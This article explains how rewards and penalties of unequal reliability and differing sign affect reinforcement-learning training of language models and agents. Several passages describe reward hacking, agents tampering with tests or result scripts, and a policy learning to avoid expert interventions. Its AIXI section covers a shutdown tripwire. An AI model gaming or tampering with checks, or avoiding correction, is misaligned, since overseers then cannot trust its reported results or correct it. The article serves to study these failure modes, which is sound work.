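# Reward and penalty signals of unequal reliability in AI training

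## Rewards, penalties and the channels that carry them

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. The system tries something and receives a number that represents approval or disapproval. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to make approved behaviour more likely and disapproved behaviour less likely. Developers of large language models use this method after an initial phase in which the model learns to predict text. Approval and disapproval are often not equally reliable, and programming is a clear example.

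A language model that is learning to write code may receive a task and write a program, which a computer then runs against a set of tests. The training software records a reward of 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) describes how to build such tasks in bulk from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An automated pipeline takes a change that a project has accepted, separates the repair from the tests that came with it, and restores the code to its broken state. The task counts as valid only if the tests fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code.

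When a model's program is tested, a fail is more reliable than a pass. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the program starts from zero and replaces that value whenever it finds a larger one. It correctly returns 8 for the list 3, 8, 5, but for −3, −8, −5 it returns 0, which is not in the list. A test suite with only positive numbers would pass this program, and a single test with only negative numbers would fail it. That failure proves the program has a bug, because a correct program would have handled the case, whereas a pass shows only that the program works on the inputs somebody thought to test.

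All this assumes the tests are right, and sometimes they aren't. The Qwen Team found tests that required a spelling mistake in the output, so a correctly spelled output would fail. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports an audit of programs that had passed an ordinary test suite but failed a stricter one. The audit confirmed an error in only about half of them, and the other half included acceptable programs that failed because of a defect in the stricter tests. In practice, a failed test is still strong evidence of a bug, and usually better evidence than a pass is of correctness.

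### From a verdict to an update

A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions. In a language model it consists of the probabilities that the model gives to possible outputs after a given prompt. A very large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, fixes those probabilities, and training changes the parameters. A reward is the number that an output receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, writes the basic update as

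$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives output a after prompt s. The gradient term is the direction in which moving the parameters makes that output more likely. Ψ is a single number for how good the output was. The step makes the output more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if Ψ is negative. Many algorithms for language models apply one Ψ to the whole output, so if one bad line in a program makes Ψ negative, the step lowers the probability of every other line too.

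The raw reward can serve as Ψ, but it makes learning erratic. If a model usually scores 7 out of 10 on a task, an answer that scores 6 is worse than usual, yet a raw reward of 6 would still make that answer more likely. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, a reference score for the same task. The difference is called the advantage. With a baseline of 7, the answer that scored 6 has an advantage of −1, so the update makes it less likely. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline reduces the random variation in the updates and, provided the baseline does not depend on the output being judged, leaves the average update unchanged.

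The model's own average makes a convenient baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a method on this basis called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same question G times, and attempt i gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The advantage is the attempt's reward, r, minus the group's mean reward, μ, all divided by the group's standard deviation, σ (a measure of how widely the G rewards spread around the mean). *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reports a typical small-scale use, in which a model with 3 billion parameters wrote Python programs for 10,239 training problems, making eight attempts at each. If two of the eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each pass then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each fail has −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. Training therefore makes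 a failing program less likely even though its reward was 0, not negative. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The formula takes the rewards as given, and training methods differ in where they get them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices to score answers nobody has read. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm uses the scores to update the policy. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued for a reward model on the practical ground that reinforcement learning needs too many trials for a person to judge each one.

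Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier. A verifier is a program or model that accepts or rejects an output during training, such as an answer checker for mathematics or the test suite in the coding example. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name and made this replacement while keeping the objective of RLHF.

One system can use both fixed rules and learned reward models. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's engineers sampled 16 attempts per question and scored mathematics and code by fixed rules, including runs against predefined test cases. For general requests they used two reward models. They trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers and the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled "safe" or "unsafe". They in effect treated the preference-based rewards as less reliable, using them only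 in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. They had found that longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

(Many of these systems also include a "KL penalty", which grows as the policy drifts away from its starting point. Despite the name, it expresses no verdict on whether an output was good.)

### What a channel is, and how channels differ

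The reward channel is the path by which approval reaches the learner, including whoever or whatever judges the output, records the verdict and delivers it. The penalty channel is the equivalent path for disapproval. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) distinguished the true reward, which reflects what the designers want, from the observed reward, which the learner receives. A problem anywhere along the path can make the two differ. The evaluating program may contain a bug, somebody may deceive the human supervisor, or the learner may hijack the transmission. In one of their examples, a software agent in a boat-racing game found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned it a high observed reward even though it lost every race.

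In the coding example, a single test suite supplies both channels, but its passes and failures deserve different degrees of trust. The channels can also come from separate systems. For example, a developer might reward an agent for passing tests and penalise it whenever a monitor finds signs of cheating in its command log. Either way, the channels can differ in three properties.

Noise is how often the verdicts are wrong. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), gives the example of a checker that compares text and may reject "0.5" because the answer key reads "1/2". Such a checker rarely approves a wrong number, so its penalties are noisy and its rewards fairly clean. A test suite with too few tests can approve wrong code, so its rewards are noisier than its penalties.

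It also matters whether the learner can cause the error. The probability of a random error, such as a rater's misclick, depends only on whether the output was actually good. An exploitable error is a wrong approval that depends on some feature the learner can produce at will. For example, if a program can pass the visible tests by storing their expected outputs, a model can learn to write programs that store them. Everitt and colleagues regard such errors as a harder problem than ordinary noise, because the observed reward need not be right even on average. Collecting more of the same rewards may therefore not reveal the error.

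Frequency is how often a signal arrives. A model that solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts receives 99 penalties for each reward. If attempts are sampled in groups of eight, about 92% of the groups contain no success, and the group-relative formula gives zero for every attempt in those groups. Frequency also changes during training, and once the model solves the problem nine times in ten, penalties are rarer than rewards. When the signal comes from users clicking a rating button, many outputs may receive neither a reward nor a penalty.

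Tamperability is how easily the learner or an outsider can corrupt the signal by interfering with how feedback is produced or delivered. A coding agent with permission to edit files might delete the test it keeps failing, or rewrite the script that reports the result, instead of fixing the program. Leike and colleagues write that an agent might tamper with the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations the reward model uses, its code, or the computer memory that holds the reward. They distinguish tampering from gaming, in which the agent exploits a badly specified reward without interfering with the feedback process. The two may also need different remedies, with better judgement for gaming and more secure software and hardware for tampering.

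The Qwen Team grades training signals on similar criteria, namely scalability, faithfulness and robustness. In its assessment, unit tests are cheap to run and relatively robust but check only a small part of what the user wants. Language models that act as judges are also cheap to run and cover more, but a stronger learner can exploit them. Expert human review does well on faithfulness and robustness but cannot scale. The team grades each signal as a whole, although a signal's approvals and disapprovals can deserve different grades.

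### False rewards and false penalties

A false reward is approval of bad behaviour, and a false penalty is disapproval of good behaviour. Researchers who study verifiers call them false positives and false negatives, respectively. These names can confuse programmers who think of a test as a bug detector. To them, a "positive" is a bug found, so a false reward is a false negative and a false penalty is a false positive.

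In group-relative training, either mistake also affects the other attempts in the group because they all share one baseline. The table shows the earlier case, in which two of eight programs are truly correct, with one wrong verdict added.

| Verdicts | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| All correct (2 passes) | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One false reward (3 passes) | +1.29 | −0.77 |
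| One false penalty (1 pass) | +2.65 | −0.38 |

The false reward moves a wrong program from −0.58 to +1.29 and weakens the reinforcement of the two correct programs by about a quarter. The false penalty moves a correct program from +1.73 to −0.38 and strengthens the reinforcement of the other correct program.

Gupta and Joshi define the error rates separately for bad and good outputs. The false-positive rate is the chance that the verifier approves a wrong output, and the false-negative rate is the chance that it rejects a right one. The fraction of rewards that are false also depends on the policy. For example, a test suite might pass every correct program and one in ten wrong ones. If a weak model writes 100 programs and 10 are correct, the suite approves those 10 plus 9 wrong ones, so nearly half of the rewards are false. If a strong model gets 90 right, the suite approves 91 programs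 and about 1% of the rewards are false. In both cases, the suite penalizes only wrong programs. Its approvals are therefore unreliable early in training and become more reliable as the model improves, at least if the model has not learned to seek out gaps in the tests.

In psychology, "negative reinforcement" makes a behaviour more frequent by taking something unpleasant away. For example, a car's warning chime stops when the driver buckles the seat belt, so the driver buckles up more often. Machine-learning papers sometimes use the phrase for a penalty instead. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses it for training in which wrong answers receive −1 and become less likely. A psychologist would call this punishment, the term for a consequence that makes a behaviour less frequent.

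Reward and penalty signals can differ in noise, frequency and how easily they can be tampered with, which raises the questions of how each difference affects a system that learns from them and which channel is safer to rely on. Penalties seem safer in the coding example because a failed test is better evidence than a passed one, but a failed test gives little indication of what the right program would look like. A model that is allowed to decline to answer can also avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by always declining.

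## When the sign of a reward changes behaviour

A developer who scores a failure as −1 appears to punish it, and one who scores it as 0 appears only to withhold a reward. Often the two choices produce exactly the same learner. An exercise in TUM's *Machine Learning Worksheet 6*, from a course at the Technical University of Munich, shows why. An agent receives +1 for reaching a goal, −1 for running into the edge of its world and 0 the rest of the time, and the student has to work out whether the signs matter or only the gaps between the numbers. Every episode, meaning one complete attempt from start to finish, lasts τ steps. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards still to come:

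$$R_t = r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots + r_\tau$$

Adding a constant C to every reward adds C(τ − t) to this sum. That amount depends on how many steps remain and not on what the agent does, so it changes every policy's return equally and leaves the best policy unchanged. For example, subtracting 2 from each reward turns +1, 0 and −1 into −1, −2 and −3. Every reward is now a penalty, and the return over a ten-step episode is 20 lower whatever the agent does, but the agent should still head for the goal.

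### Scores within a group

Group-relative training cancels such constants by construction. *Shop-R1* (2025), which trained language models to imitate online shoppers, includes a short proof. Replace every reward r in a group with αr + β, where α is positive. The mean becomes αμ + β and the standard deviation becomes ασ, so the advantage is

$$\frac{(\alpha r_i + \beta) - (\alpha\mu + \beta)}{\alpha\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

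which is what it was before. Going from 0/1 scoring to −1/+1 scoring is the case α = 2, β = −1. Two successes in eight attempts therefore still give +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure.

If there are only two possible scores, then the advantages depend only on how many attempts succeeded. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, derive the formula for k successes among N attempts:

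$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{N-k}}$$

| Successes in eight attempts | Each success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

When only one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each, so the totals balance. When only one fails, the signs are reversed. The rarer outcome therefore gets the stronger update per attempt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of the whole step for a question is proportional to the group's standard deviation, which is 0.5 when the eight attempts split evenly, 0.33 when one differs from the rest, and 0 when all eight agree.

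The advantage formula is undefined when all the scores are identical. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting the advantage to zero, whether the scores are all −1 or all +1. The KL penalty remains, however, and can still change the model's parameters. Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on four olympiad problems that their model never solved, and its answers quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens (word fragments). They think this happened because short answers receive a smaller KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also found that the KL penalty dominated training on 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts.

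Keeping the old ranking guarantees the equivalence when there are two scores but not when there are three, although *Shop-R1* states the rule without this limit. Suppose three attempts score 1, 0 and −1, where the 0 might belong to an answer that declines the question. Their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the developer changes the −1 to −3, the ranking stays the same but the advantages become +0.98, +0.39 and −1.37, so training now makes the middle answer more likely.

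A smaller penalty does not always have a smaller effect. *ViRA* (2026) considers a group of twelve attempts in which eleven score the same and one scores slightly less. That attempt gets −3.32 however small the gap, whereas a wrong answer in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers gets only −1.

### When the agent can end the episode

The worksheet's argument holds only if every episode has the same length. Suppose instead that an agent starts in a maze, 12 steps from a goal that earns it 10 points. An exit one step away ends the episode and gives no points, and a time limit stops any episode after 100 steps. The designer also adds a constant to the reward for each step. The table shows the total reward for three behaviours.

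| Constant per step | Walk to the goal | Take the exit | Wander until time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | **−1** | −100 |
| −0.5 | **+4** | −0.5 | −50 |
| 0 | **+10** | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | +22 | +1 | **+100** |

The best policy is to leave at once if each step has a penalty of 1, and to wander without ever reaching the goal if each step has a reward of 1. The agent does what the designer intended only if this per-step constant is between about −0.91 and +0.11.

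The sign matters because the agent receives no further rewards or penalties after the episode ends. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for such environments, notes that theorists typically represent termination as an absorbing state, one the agent can never leave, with a reward of 0. Zero is better than −1 per step and worse than +1 per step, so shifting all the other rewards changes how attractive it is to end the episode. If the maze kept adding its constant until step 100 in every case, each total in a row would include the same 100 constants, and reaching the goal would always give the highest total.

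Some researchers have chosen the sign on purpose. In *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), the designers kept all learned rewards negative for a landing task because episodes that ended had usually succeeded. They used positive rewards for two fixed-length tasks and called that choice arbitrary. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes an unwanted effect in a simulated balancing task, where a policy could limit its total penalty by ending the episode early. Its suggested remedies include an extra penalty for termination and an "alive bonus" for each step survived. According to the paper, earlier work had not stressed this danger enough.

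Ending an episode can act as a penalty even when nobody has assigned one. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could stop a policy that was going wrong. In one version, the stop ended the episode but the reward for interventions was always zero. The policy still learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate collapsed. A stop cut off all later rewards, and that loss outweighed everything else in training. To prevent this, the researchers treated the stop as an interruption, so that the algorithm still counted the estimated value of what would have followed.

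A language model also ends its own episodes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that an answer is complete when the model emits a special end token, so the policy determines the length. This is harmless if the developer gives one undiscounted reward for the whole answer, because a constant added to that reward counts only once at any length. A penalty on each token brings back the problem of the maze. At 0.001 points per token, a 3,000-token solution loses 3 points, so if a correct answer is worth 1 point, the total is −2. Fatemi and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might stop early instead of solving the problem. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) raises a similar concern about agents that can run code or search the web. Strong penalties on tool use early in training may produce a policy that avoids tools altogether.

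### Death as a reward of zero

The most general treatment of these effects is theoretical. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler ones more weight. At each time step the agent acts and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. For technical reasons, the probabilities that AIXI assigns to the possible percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

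$$L_\mu = 1 - \sum_{e} \mu(e \mid \text{history}, a)$$

Here μ(e | history, a) is the probability of percept e given the history and action a. Death means no percept arrives. The agent is a rule that turns a history ending in a percept into an action, so without a new percept it cannot act again.

They then prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. This is because expected reward is a sum of rewards weighted by their probabilities, so a missing outcome adds nothing. Suppose an action brings a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0.5 with probability 0.2, which leaves a 0.1 chance of death. The expected reward for that step is (0.7 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. Adding an explicit death state with probability 0.1 and reward 0 also gives 0.8.

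Martin and colleagues prove that the sign of the rewards can determine whether an agent that already knows its true environment seeks or avoids death. An action that leads to certain death has a value of 0. If rewards are never negative, and some available action has a value other than 0, that action's value must be positive, so the agent avoids death. If all rewards are negative, every way of staying alive has a negative value, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. The same shift would not change the agent's behaviour if it always received another percept.

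Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a tripwire, a mechanism that shuts an AI system down when it becomes dangerous. Existing proposals needed an explicit condition for the shutdown, and a sufficiently intelligent agent might find a way around it. An agent with only negative rewards would need no such condition, because it would have an incentive to destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough. This might happen before it could improve itself to a dangerous level.

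The proposal has serious limits, and the paper states several of them. An agent that seeks its own destruction is a safety risk, and someone would have to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself. No computer can run AIXI, and agents that computers can run may behave differently. The zero reward for death also comes from the formalism, since a designer who adds an explicit death state can give it any reward.

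Learning could also weaken the tripwire. AIXI never observes its own death, so each risky step it survives is evidence that the environment is safe. Martin and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, AIXI's estimate of the chance of dying on the path it actually takes falls to zero, even if the true chance does not. It may still believe that an action it has never tried would be fatal. But an agent that had survived dangerous actions might stop expecting them to be fatal.

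Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, have since argued that it is just as natural to interpret the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. The theorem about signs still holds mathematically, but it describes an attitude to death only if the missing probability represents death.

### A bias in learning by imitation

The sign of the reward also mattered in practice when researchers trained agents to imitate experts. In adversarial imitation learning, a discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner earns reward for actions that the discriminator attributes to the expert. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, and another, log D, is always negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that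 the choice of formula could matter more than anything the discriminator had learned.

In Kostrikov and colleagues' simplest example, the expert moves from a start state to a middle state and then to a goal. With the positive formula, a fully trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.30 for the first move, 0.48 for the second, and almost nothing for going back from the middle to the start, which the expert never does. If rewards lose 1% of their value with each step of delay, the expert's route is worth 0.77. A learner that goes back to the start once before reaching the goal collects 1.06, so the imitation reward is higher for a detour that the expert never took. Kostrikov and colleagues acknowledge that Andrew Ng and colleagues had described such loops in 1999. The always-negative formula causes the opposite failure in tasks where the agent should keep going, because the agent can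 avoid further penalties by ending the episode.

Kostrikov and colleagues isolated the effect in an experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They left the discriminator untrained and fixed its output at 0.5, so the robot received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A fall ends the episode in Hopper, so a constant reward for continuing was enough to teach the robot a good deal about staying upright. On tasks where a robot arm had to finish quickly, the same reward formula failed completely, even with 600 expert demonstrations.

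Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the bias by having the discriminator learn a reward for the state after the end of an episode, instead of leaving it at 0. Ending an episode then becomes valuable only if the expert finishes early. With this change and a more efficient training method, the arm learned its tasks from human demonstrations. *DERAIL* (2020) later turned the three-state example into two diagnostic tests, one where every reward is +1 and one where every reward is −1. An algorithm with a bias towards ending early does well on the negative version and badly on the positive one.

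Reward models trained on human preferences have a related weakness. A preference between two answers shows which is better, but not whether either should score above or below zero. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) analyses a case in which adding a constant to all the learned scores fits the preference data equally well. If an agent then uses those scores as rewards in episodes of varying length, the constant can determine whether the agent benefits from ending the episode. Researchers have often avoided the problem by making every episode the same length.

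### Estimates that start at zero

Adding a constant to every reward can also affect learning when it leaves the best policy unchanged. Many algorithms estimate the value of each action, which is the total reward expected to follow it, and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. In a task that never ends, they usually multiply a reward k steps away by γ^k, with γ slightly below 1, to keep the total finite. Adding b to every reward then adds b/(1 − γ) to every true value. With γ = 0.99, a shift of −0.5 lowers all the true values by 50.

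A neural network's first outputs are usually near 0, so the agent's estimates start there even when a shift in the rewards lowers their correct values by 50 points. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) showed that shifting the rewards is equivalent to starting the estimates at a different level. After a negative shift, such as a penalty on every step, the estimates for actions the agent has tried fall towards −50 while those for untried actions stay near 0, so the agent tries something new. After a positive shift, such as a reward on every step, the estimates for familiar actions rise above those for untried ones, and the agent sticks with what it knows.

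The experiments by Sun and colleagues mostly fitted this account. In a maze with a single reward at the goal, a negative shift made learning much faster and beat a standard method that encourages visits to rarely seen places. If reaching the goal ends the episode, some of the benefit may come from the penalty for delay rather than from exploration. When the agent had to learn from a fixed set of recorded data, a positive shift helped and a negative shift hurt, because caution is useful when the agent cannot test its guesses. In five exploration tasks, adding a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar situations made a standard algorithm worse, because the bonus was always positive. The bonus helped once the researchers subtracted a constant to make it negative.

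Fatemi and colleagues report an effect of sign in language models that may have a similar origin. They used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, which uses a second network's prediction of the reward as the baseline. Every attempt at four unsolvable problems scored −0.5. GRPO would have turned these identical scores into advantages of zero, but under PPO the answers grew longer as the training loss fell. In their analysis, the prediction starts near 0 and never quite reaches −0.5, so each failure scores slightly worse than predicted. The algorithm averages the resulting loss over all the tokens in the answer, so a longer answer dilutes it. By the same reasoning, positive rewards favour shorter answers. Four problems are weak evidence for this mechanism, but the experiment does show that a constant penalty can change behaviour under PPO.

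### Outcomes that receive no feedback

In the maze, in AIXI and in imitation learning, the added constant applied to some outcomes but not others. The sign of a reward matters when some outcomes receive no feedback and the training software counts them as zero. The sign can matter even in group-relative training, which otherwise cancels constants. Suppose the software approves one of four attempts, disapproves another, and has no verdict on the other two because a checker timed out or no human rater responded, so it records 0 for both.

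| Scores for approval and disapproval | Approved attempt | Disapproved attempt | Each attempt with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0 and −1 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 1 and −1 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |

The gap between approval and disapproval is 1 in both of the first two rows, but training discourages unjudged attempts as if they had failed when the developer only rewards, and reinforces them as if they had succeeded when the developer only penalises. Leaving the unjudged attempts out of the group makes all three schemes equivalent, since the approved attempt then gets +1 and the disapproved one −1 under each.

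## How a model learns from a reward and from a penalty

A reward and a penalty for the same output push a model equally far in opposite directions. But when training repeats the push many times, they have quite different effects. We can see why in a model with only three possible tokens.

Before choosing a token, a language model gives every candidate a score, the logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1, so raising one logit takes probability from all the other tokens. Zhu and colleagues worked out how feedback moves the logits. If the model samples token y and receives R, which is +1 for a reward and −1 for a penalty, then

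$$\Delta z_y \propto R\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v \propto -R\,\pi_y\,\pi_v \ \text{ for every other token } v$$

where z is a logit and π a probability. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model samples A. A reward changes their logits by +0.25, −0.15 and −0.10, and a penalty changes them by −0.25, +0.15 and +0.10. The penalty raises B more than C only because B was already more likely. The feedback contained no information about either.

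In the table, the model receives the same feedback on A repeatedly, with a step size of 1, far larger than in real training. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. With three tokens, it ranges from 0, when one token has all the probability, to 1.10, when all three are equally likely.

| Feedback on A | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
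| One reward | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Ten rewards | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| One penalty | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 1.07 |
| Ten penalties | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

After ten rewards, the model samples A 92% of the time. B and C might be just as good, but the model now samples them so rarely that almost every further reward goes to A. After ten penalties instead, the model samples A only 8% of the time, so it seldom receives another penalty for it. Most of A's lost probability goes to B, which was the second most likely option from the start, so penalties can also concentrate probability. Entropy rises at first, as the odds even out, and falls once B begins to dominate.

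### Training on only one kind of feedback

Zhu and colleagues tested rewards and penalties separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and the smaller Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. The models attempted each problem eight times. One version of the training used only the correct answers and another only the wrong ones. The researchers had to switch off the usual normalisation because it turns identical scores into zeros.

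They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 indicates what share of the problems the model can solve at all. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent. AIME 2025 is a harder competition with 30 problems.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
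| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Penalties, plus rewards at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, training with penalties alone raised accuracy by 12.5 points, nearly as much as GRPO, although no update directly reinforced a correct answer. It did not change pass@256. Rewards alone gave a similar gain in accuracy but cut pass@256 by 5.7 points, so the model could no longer solve some problems that it could once solve in 256 attempts. Entropy stayed close to its original level under penalties but dropped quickly under rewards. The AIME results at 256 attempts are weaker evidence because penalties beat GRPO by only one problem, which is worth 3.3 points.

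Qwen3-4B has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length, and a mode without such reasoning. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the second mode, where it had stronger abilities that it was not using. Penalties alone brought its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores in thinking mode, and GRPO reached 93.9%. Rewards alone did not improve it. The researchers attribute this to rewards strengthening whatever the model currently does most, which can suppress a better method it is already capable of.

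The last row of the table shows their proposed compromise, Weighted-REINFORCE, which keeps penalties at full strength and multiplies rewards by 0.1. It matched the best accuracy on MATH and lost almost no accuracy at 256 attempts. Penalty-only training made the model noticeably worse after hundreds of updates, but Weighted-REINFORCE did not. Zhu and colleagues concluded that long training runs may need some reward. They acknowledged that they had mostly studied Qwen models, which are unusually good at reasoning before this kind of training.

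### Where the result holds

The choice of model mattered a great deal. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models with a different set of mathematics problems. Their standard for comparison was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that learns from right and wrong answers together.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that Zhu and colleagues used, rewards alone and penalties alone both helped, but less than the combination. Penalties alone matched DAPO at 32 attempts. The second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had already learned to reason from another model's solutions, and either kind of feedback alone made it worse. Penalties did less harm than rewards on problems outside the training set.

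The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, had received no such preparation, and it failed in two ways. Under rewards alone, its score dropped sharply and then recovered, because it had learned to guess the answer without working through the problem. Under penalties alone, its score fluctuated and its output eventually became garbled characters. Tang and colleagues attribute the garbling to the mechanism in the three-token example. Each penalty moves probability away from likely tokens, and if nothing reinforces a good one, some of that probability keeps reaching tokens that make no sense.

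Tang and colleagues' experiments do support giving penalties more weight. They multiplied the advantages of right or wrong answers by factors between 0.2 and 5 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the ratio between the two mattered much more than their absolute size. The best ratio was 0.5, with right answers counting half as much as wrong ones. This is much milder than the 0.1 that Zhu and colleagues chose, though the two groups started from different algorithms. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, Weighted-REINFORCE also averaged about one point higher than DAPO over five benchmarks on all three models.

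Other researchers adjust the balance between rewards and penalties to control a model's entropy. *EntroPIC* (2025) proves that, with two possible rewards and an average advantage of zero, training only on successes lowers entropy and training only on failures raises it. Its method adjusts the two weights during training to hold entropy steady. *EAPO* (2026) does something similar for open-ended questions, setting the weight of good answers by comparing the model's current entropy with its entropy at the start. According to the paper, earlier findings about the two kinds of feedback came only from tasks with checkable answers. Researchers have still done little to test whether penalties are as useful for open-ended writing as they are for math.

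### Penalties on stored examples

In the experiments so far, the model itself had just produced the answers that training penalised. Developers also penalise stored examples, such as answers that people rejected months earlier or private information that a model should forget. The usual method lowers the logarithm of the stored text's probability. For a single token this changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_y = -(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\pi_v$$

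If the penalised token is A in the earlier example, the changes are −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2, twice as large as before, because the earlier formula also multiplies by π, which is 0.5 for A. When a model learns from its own samples, this factor reflects how often the token comes up. A model that gives a token a probability of 0.01 will produce it, and receive the penalty, about once in a hundred attempts. The training schedule determines how often a stored example comes up, no matter how unlikely the model is to produce it.

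| Probability of the penalised token | Push on its logit from each stored example | Average push per attempt on the model's own samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.0099 |
| 0.0001 | −0.9999 | −0.0001 |

When a model trains on its own samples, the average push against a bad output fades as that output becomes rare. If it trains on stored examples instead, the push approaches −1 and stays there, even when the model has almost stopped producing the output.

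Penalising a rare output also shifts probability from other unpenalised outputs to the most likely one. Ren (2025) calls this the squeezing effect in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a stored example penalises the third. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The penalised token loses less than 0.01, while the second token loses more than half its probability, and the most likely token gains everything the other two lose. Penalising the most likely token instead would give 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01, a slightly more even spread.

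Whether a penalty preserves variety therefore depends on what it penalises. Tang and colleagues likewise found that entropy rose when they strengthened the penalties on the tokens to which the model had given the highest probability, and fell when they strengthened the penalties on the least likely tokens. A model learning from its own samples is mostly penalised for outputs to which it gave a high probability, which helps to explain why Zhu and colleagues saw so little loss of variety.

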